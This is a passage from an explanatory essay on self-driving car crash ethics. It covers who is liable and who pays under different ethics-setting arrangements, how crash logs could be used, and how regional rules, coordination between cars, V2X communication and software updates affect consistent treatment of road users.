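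The Directive doesn't give the victim a claim against the owner, because it covers only businesses such as manufacturers and importers. National law might give the victim one, and might also let the manufacturer recover some of the compensation from the owner.

If a passenger dies after choosing altruistic mode, the manufacturer could try to reduce its liability by arguing that the passenger was partly at fault, but it would be odd to treat generosity as a fault. The manufacturer would do better to argue that the car wasn't defective, since it did what that mode was supposed to do. The family could reply that the public doesn't expect any car to drive its passenger into a barrier.

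### What would a state owe?

If a country requires every car to minimise deaths, the car in the three-path case hits the barrier and kills its passenger. The legislature chose that result, but prosecutors don't charge legislators with homicide for how they vote. The manufacturer also has a strong defence, unless its software didn't follow the required setting.

The passenger's family may also struggle to get compensation from the manufacturer. Under the EU Directive, a company isn't liable if the defect that caused the damage resulted from complying with legal requirements. The family could argue that the car was unsafe, but the manufacturer would reply that the law required it to be built that way.

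This exemption helps only if the law dictated what the car did. The UN rules only require cars to aim to reduce the severity of an unavoidable collision, which leaves the manufacturer to choose between braking and the barrier. A company that chose the barrier couldn't say the law required it to.

When no company is liable, the Directive allows, but doesn't require, member states to compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably one that doesn't use public money. These schemes are for people harmed by defective products, so if a court found nothing wrong with the car, the family might not be eligible.

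There is a good moral case for the state to pay anyway. The state required the passenger to bear a risk for other people's benefit, so those people should share the cost. Several countries already compensate people injured by vaccines that the state required or recommended, even when nobody made a mistake.

One objection is that the passenger had already benefited, because the same rule made her safer whenever she was a pedestrian. But that may not be true of people who travel mostly by car, and a small child has no say in accepting that trade-off.

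Compensation would also be cheap. Suppose the mandatory setting led to ten deaths a year in a country with 30 million driverless cars. If the state paid each family $14.2 million, the figure the US Department of Transportation uses for the value of a statistical life, the cost would be about $4.70 per car per year, which a small charge on insurance could cover.

A utilitarian would compensate the victim's family because the money helps them and makes the rule easier to accept. On Wright's Kantian view, a person whose right gives way can still complain of being wronged, and the payment acknowledges that complaint. A deontologist who thinks the state may never sacrifice an innocent passenger would say that no payment makes the rule permissible. Their remedy is to challenge the law in court, preferably before it causes a death.

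The state owes the family an explanation as well. It should publish the setting in advance and investigate each death in which the setting affected the outcome. If the rule causes more harm than expected, the legislature should change it.

### Are voters answerable for a regional setting?

A legislature may choose a regional setting, in which case the state's duties are much the same. If a company instead adapts its cars to each market, the company has made the choice, even if it copied the results of a local survey. People who played the Moral Machine never agreed to set the rules for anyone's car, so a manufacturer can't pass its responsibility to them.

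Voters have more responsibility because they know that elections have consequences. But a voter usually picks a party for many reasons, has almost no chance of deciding the result and may have opposed the setting. It would be unfair to treat each voter as partly guilty of killing the bystander.

It's more reasonable to hold voters answerable as a group. All of them, including those who voted against the setting, can share the cost of compensation through taxes, just as they do when a court orders their government to compensate someone. They also have some duty to reconsider the rule after a death. A voter who supports a setting because it shifts danger onto an unpopular minority deserves more blame than one who simply misjudged its effects.

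If a tourist dies under a regional setting, she had no vote for the legislature that chose it, and her family can't vote against its members at the next election. A compensation scheme should therefore cover visitors as well as residents.

### What would the crash record show?

In each arrangement, investigators would need to know which setting the car was using and whether it made a difference.

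| Arrangement | Who chose | Who might face prosecution | Who would probably pay | Evidence of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker-chosen | The company | Staff or the company, for gross negligence or concealment | Insurer or company | Software, test results and internal documents |
| Personal | The owner, from the company's options | The owner, and the company if it offered an illegal option | Insurer or company, perhaps the owner | Log of who changed the setting, and what the menu told them |
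| Mandatory | The legislature | The company, if it departed from the rule | Insurer, or a public scheme | The published rule and the software version |
| Regional, set by law | The region's legislature | The company, if its car used the wrong setting | Insurer, or a public scheme | The same, plus the car's location |

A useful record would contain the setting, the people the car had detected, the paths it considered and their scores. Investigators could then rerun the decision with a different setting to see whether the owner's choice changed the outcome. If the owner had set the knob to 0.6 in the three-path case, the barrier would have scored 0.24 and the pavement 0.20, and the car would have mounted the pavement. At the impartial position of 0.5, the scores would have been 0.20 and 0.25, and the car would have hit the barrier instead.

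But investigators might also find that the car had overestimated the passenger's risk from hitting the barrier. If the true risk was 0.3 instead of 0.4, the barrier should have scored 0.18, and the car should have hit it even with the knob at 0.6. The bystander would then have died because of both the owner's setting and the company's mistake, and without the scores, the owner and the company could each blame the other.

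European courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence like this, and must presume a defect if it refuses. According to the recitals, they should also presume a defect if a car lacks a data log that the law requires. In Britain, the 2024 Act lets the government demand documents and interviews, and makes it a crime to destroy information to keep it from investigators. Companies should keep old versions of their software, since an update could make it impossible to reproduce the decision.

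The moral principle in the software affects how useful the car's record of a crash is. A utilitarian score is easy to inspect, but it shows that the car accepted a particular risk of death. A prosecutor could show the jury the 0.5 expected deaths calculated for the bystander. The defence could use the same record to show that braking had 1.0 expected deaths. A company might still prefer a system that never records such numbers, which would make it harder to learn from the crash.

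A constraint is simpler to check. If the rule was "never mount the pavement", the car either broke it or didn't. Following the rule is a good defence, but it doesn't show that the rule was sensible. If a pedestrian died because the car would not cross an empty pavement, the family would want to know why anybody wrote the rule. Kantian designs have a similar difficulty, because the software contains the rule but not the designer's reasons, which a court would have to look for in emails and meeting notes.

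The behavior of a car that learned to drive from examples is the hardest to explain. Investigators can replay the crash in simulation, with the bystander moved or the passenger removed, and see whether the car behaves differently. These tests may reveal a pattern without showing that anyone intended it.

In a European claim for compensation, this would often help the victim. The recitals list machine learning among the complexities that can make a defect too hard to prove, and the victim then needs to show only that a defect is likely. They also state that a manufacturer remains liable for harmful behaviour its product develops unexpectedly. In a criminal trial, the same complexity would help the defendant, because the prosecutor would have to prove what the company's staff knew or should have known about a priority that nobody had written down.

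## Would people be treated consistently?

Courts deal with a death after it happens. Before any crash, people also want to know what treatment they can count on from the cars around them. "Consistent" treatment could mean four things:

- **Like cases alike:** two cars in the same situation take the same path.
- **Equal protection:** each person's safety counts the same, whether they are inside the car or outside it.
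- **Predictability:** other road users can tell what the car will do.
- **Stability:** a software update doesn't move danger from one person to another unless somebody has decided that it should.

An arrangement can have some of these without the others. If the law made every car protect its passengers first, like cases would be treated alike, but pedestrians would get less protection than passengers. A car that chose at random between two people would protect them equally, but nobody could predict whom it would hit.

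| Arrangement | Like cases alike | Equal protection | Predictability | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Yes, if the rule is precise | Only if the rule is impartial | Good once the rule is public | Good, since changing the rule takes a new law |
| Regional | Only within a region | Depends on each region's rule | Good for residents, worse for visitors | Good within each region |
| Personal | No | No, unless the law limits the choice | Poor | Poor, since owners can change it at any time |
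| Maker-chosen | Only within one make | Depends on the company | Poor unless the company publishes it | Poor, since the company can change it overnight |
| No ethics setting | Mostly | Ignores who people are, but leaves the danger with whoever is in the lane | Very good | Good, since there is little to change |

Even a mandatory setting can treat like cases differently. Suppose the law requires all cars to minimise expected deaths, and cars from two companies meet the three-path case. One company's software estimates the passenger's risk of dying if the car hits the barrier at 0.45, and the other's estimates it at 0.55. Mounting the pavement would cause 0.5 expected deaths, so the first car hits the barrier and the second mounts the pavement. Both comply with the law. If the law also banned mounting the pavement, both would hit the barrier.

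### The same car on both sides of a border

If the car carries two passengers, each with a 0.4 chance of dying at the barrier, the expected deaths are 0.8 for hitting the barrier, 0.5 for mounting the pavement and 1.0 for braking. In a country whose law requires cars to save the most people, the car mounts the pavement and endangers a bystander. Across the border, the law requires cars to save pedestrians, as most Japanese respondents in one survey wanted, so the car hits the barrier and endangers its passengers. With only one passenger, it would hit the barrier in both countries.

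Regional ethics settings could mean that a pedestrian who would be unhurt in one country is killed in another. This seems arbitrary, but different speed limits can have the same effect, and few people think every country must therefore have the same limit.

But a speed limit mostly trades safety against time, whereas these two laws trade one person's safety against another's. Whether this matters depends on whether both laws are morally acceptable. For a utilitarian, "save pedestrians" leads to 0.3 more expected deaths in this crash, so it is the same kind of mistake as a badly chosen speed limit. Someone who thinks a car may never bring a bystander into a crash would say that the "save the most" country allows a wrongful killing. But if both laws are reasonable answers to a disputed question, as Wright's view allows, crossing from one to the other is much like a change of speed limit. The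 car should then tell its passengers when the rule changes, just as a road sign marks a new speed limit.

Consistency also depends on whether a car uses the setting of the country it is in or the country it comes from. *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) points out that cars avoiding a crash together have to agree on a common ethical choice, which is harder if cars from different nations have different guidelines built in. If cars switched settings at the border, every car on a given road would follow the same rule, whereas if they kept their home country's setting, a pedestrian's protection would depend on where the approaching car came from.

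### How two cars with the same rule can collide

Sharing a rule isn't always enough. Suppose two driverless cars, each with one passenger, meet on a narrow road, too close to stop. A grass verge on the north side has room for one of them. Each car can stay on the road or move on to the verge. If they collide, each passenger has a 0.5 chance of dying. If a car moves on to the verge without a collision, its passenger has a 0.02 chance of dying. The table shows the total expected deaths.

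| | Westbound car holds its line | Westbound car moves to the verge |
|---|---|---|
| Eastbound car holds its line | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Eastbound car moves to the verge | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Both cars are programmed to minimise expected deaths. If each planner assumes that the other car will stay on course, both cars move to the verge and collide there. If each assumes that the other will move, both stay on course and collide on the road. The rule ranks the outcomes correctly but doesn't determine which car should move.

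It is normal to plan on the assumption that the other car will carry on as before. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) defines an evasive manoeuvre partly by whether it avoids a collision on that assumption. The assumption works well when only one car reacts.

*Decentralised Cooperative Collision Avoidance with Reference-Free Model Predictive Control* (Wartnaby and Bellan, 2019) describes a similar problem in simulation. Two identical cars were in the outer lanes of a three-lane road, with an obstacle ahead of each and a gap between them. Both planned to take the gap. Each then received the other's plan and switched to braking, which made the gap look free, so both aimed for it again. When one car started five metres ahead, it went through first and the other followed. But Wartnaby and Bellan warn that the switching can continue even when the cars' positions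 differ slightly.

*The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem* (Johnson, 2019) compares this kind of deadlock to two people in a crowd who keep stepping into each other's way. This is a nuisance for pedestrians, but it can end in a crash for heavy vehicles because they can't stop immediately.

Wartnaby and Bellan suggest adding some random noise and making each car tend to stick to its previous plan. If each car on the narrow road tossed a coin, they would have a 50% chance of choosing compatible moves. Tossing again after each clash until their moves were compatible would reduce the chance of still being in conflict to about 6% after four rounds, but the cars might not have time for four rounds.

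A convention works faster. *Flow improvement caused by agents who ignore traffic rules* (2009) describes two people heading straight for each other. They avoid a collision if both step to their own left or both to their own right, so either convention works if they share it. On the narrow road, only the eastbound car moves on to the verge under "keep left", and only the westbound car does under "keep right".

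The convention would work even if both owners had chosen selfish settings, because the eastbound passenger is safer on the verge than in a head-on collision, and the westbound passenger is safest if her car stays on course. So a shared convention can prevent a crash even when the cars' values differ, and identical values may not be enough without one.

Some rules also need to specify whether they apply to each car separately or to several cars jointly. Naumov and Yew (2019), in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, imagine two cars heading towards four stranded pedestrians, with a bus beside each car. Both cars follow the passenger-first policy that Mercedes later disowned. If the policy applies to each car separately, it forbids swerving into a bus, which would certainly kill the car's own passengers, but allows moves that might end in a head-on collision between the two cars. If it applies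 to the cars jointly, they coordinate to avoid each other and hit the pedestrians. But a joint rule could also sacrifice one Mercedes passenger to save two in another Mercedes, which the company's customers would be unlikely to expect.

### What communication adds

Cars can avoid some of these conflicts by sending each other their plans. In simulations reported in *LAST-V2X* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two cars on crossing paths passed without touching in all ten runs when both could communicate. When only one could, they touched in two runs out of ten, the same as when neither could. In another test, a car couldn't see that a vehicle two places ahead had braked hard. It never crashed when the car between them passed on a warning, but it crashed in nine runs out of ten when that car had no radio. Ten runs is a small sample, but these results suggest that a common communication standard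 may protect people even if companies use different ethics settings.

*Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) simulated motorway lane changes that needed another car's help. When cars shared their intended paths instead of assuming that others would keep a constant speed, the success rate rose from 57% to 85% in lighter traffic and from 41% to 79% in denser traffic. The failures were mostly abandoned or late lane changes, not crashes. The simulation gave cars almost exact knowledge of one another's plans, so real messages might help less. *When Cooperation Should End* (2026) adds that cars need a way to cancel a joint manoeuvre if traffic changes unexpectedly.

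Personal settings could distort this cooperation. Wartnaby and Bellan's cars broadcast both the path they plan to take and the one they would take if others made room. They also send a number showing how much they need that room:

importance = 1 − (cost of desired path / cost of planned path)

Suppose the desired path gets 2 penalty points for discomfort, and the planned path gets 10 for the danger to the passenger. The importance is 0.8. If the owner's setting doubles the weight on the passenger's safety, the planned path gets 20 points and the importance rises to 0.9. Other cars would then do more to make room, although the passenger is in no more danger than before. A common standard would have to require every car to calculate importance with the same weights, whatever its owner had chosen.

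### Settings that pedestrians can't see

With a personal setting, the bystander's risk in the original three-path case is 0 or 0.5, depending on the owner's choice. If a quarter of owners choose a setting that endangers her, her average risk is 0.125. She can't see which setting an approaching car has, and she has no say in it.

Selfish settings would differ from the hidden risks pedestrians already face, such as a stranger's worn tyres. The law sets a minimum standard for tyres, and nobody lets them wear down in order to move danger on to someone else. If the law allowed selfish settings, it would be approving of owners who do move danger on to others.

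Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, surveyed 1,502 people in the UK about a driverless bus and held workshops with 15 people. They list equal protection for all road users among the public's "ethical red lines". Their survey only weakly supports this, because respondents were close to neutral (an average of 5.2 out of 10) on whether the bus should put its passengers first in an unavoidable collision with another vehicle, even at other people's expense.

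One remedy would be to display the setting on the outside of the car. Yoo and Slavkovik, in *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction*, want manufacturers to advertise their cars' ethical principles. But their model suggests that disclosure could have a side effect. A pedestrian is about to cross illegally. She knows that some cars put outsiders first and others put passengers first, but can't tell which kind is coming. If the outsider-first cars stop for her and the others don't, crossing is worth the risk only if the share that stop is at least:

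p = (e − a) / (c − a)

Here a is the value to the pedestrian of being hit, c is the value of crossing while the car stops, and e is the value of waiting. With made-up values of −10, 1 and 0, p is 10/11, so she crosses only if at least about 91% of cars would stop. If a sign told her that a particular car always stops, she could step out in front of it every time. Owners who chose generous settings might then face more delays than owners who chose selfish ones, which would give them a reason to switch.

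The model probably exaggerates this problem. Its passenger-first cars risk hitting a pedestrian rather than stop, so they drive aggressively instead of only favoring passengers when a crash is unavoidable. A real passenger-first car would still brake for a pedestrian whenever braking was safe for its passengers.

More basically, a bystander may have no time to use a display. A car at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres in two seconds. Small children wouldn't understand the display, and blind people couldn't see it. Even someone who read it in time would only learn that she had less protection.

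Publishing the rule in advance is more useful. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) proposes a plain-language "safety contract" explaining how robotaxis behave around cyclists, school buses, emergency crews and other predictable exceptions. A government or company with one ethics setting could add its crash rule to this contract. If owners chose their own settings, the contract could state only the limits on their choices.

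### What an update can change

An update can change who is in danger even if the setting stays the same. Suppose an owner sets the ethical knob to 0.6 and the manufacturer later lowers its estimate of the passenger's risk at the barrier from 0.4 to 0.3. In the three-path case, her car now hits the barrier instead of mounting the pavement. If the new estimate is right, the update is an improvement, but the owner should still know that her choice now has a different effect.

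A mandatory setting has the same weakness if the law states only a goal, because companies can still revise their estimates. A regulator could require them to run a fixed set of crash scenarios before each update and report every scenario in which the update changes who would bear the danger. The regulator shouldn't forbid such changes, because keeping a known mistake would be worse than being inconsistent.

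### The case against one rule for every car

Reed and colleagues warn that vehicles with the same software are all exposed to the same fault. A mistaken moral rule would likewise affect every car that used it. Suppose any rule has a one-in-five chance of containing a mistake that would kill 50 extra people a year if every car followed it. If five companies each supplied a fifth of the cars and chose their own rules, each mistaken rule would kill ten extra people a year. The average would be ten extra deaths a year with either one shared rule or five separate ones, but separate rules would cut the chance of all 50 deaths from one in five to about one in 3,000, provided the companies' mistakes were independent.

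They might not be. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) argues that systems built from the same training data or underlying models tend to fail the same people. Cars from five companies that trained on similar recordings could all be bad at detecting wheelchair users, so variety between brands would protect those users less than calculated.

Variety can also help people learn. Much of the research on this concerns hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that when many decision-makers switch to the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each one alone. That result doesn't transfer directly to cars, because they don't choose from a shared pool of applicants.

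*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) presents a more relevant result, from a model in which people repeatedly pick whichever of two options has done better so far. If everyone shares one record, a run of bad luck can make them all abandon the better option. Several groups with separate records are more likely, over a long enough period, to produce the evidence that identifies the better option.

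Hedden and Raghavan don't think this is a decisive objection to a single algorithm. A system can deliberately experiment, as many online platforms do, and discrimination may be easier to detect when every result comes from the same algorithm. A central authority can also correct a mistake in every car at once, whereas five companies might take years to agree that it was a mistake.

Learning also requires enough cases to compare, and crashes that involve a choice of victim are very rare. Five crash settings could run side by side for years without anyone learning which was best, while people on the same street got different protection. Comparing them in simulations would be quicker and wouldn't put anyone at risk.

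Everyday driving offers far more evidence. Companies could try different gaps when passing cyclists, all above a legal minimum, and count near misses as well as injuries. Participants in Reed and colleagues' study similarly wanted the same safety standard for every vehicle but some freedom for operators to adapt the driving style. If one gap proved clearly safer, the regulator could make it the new minimum.
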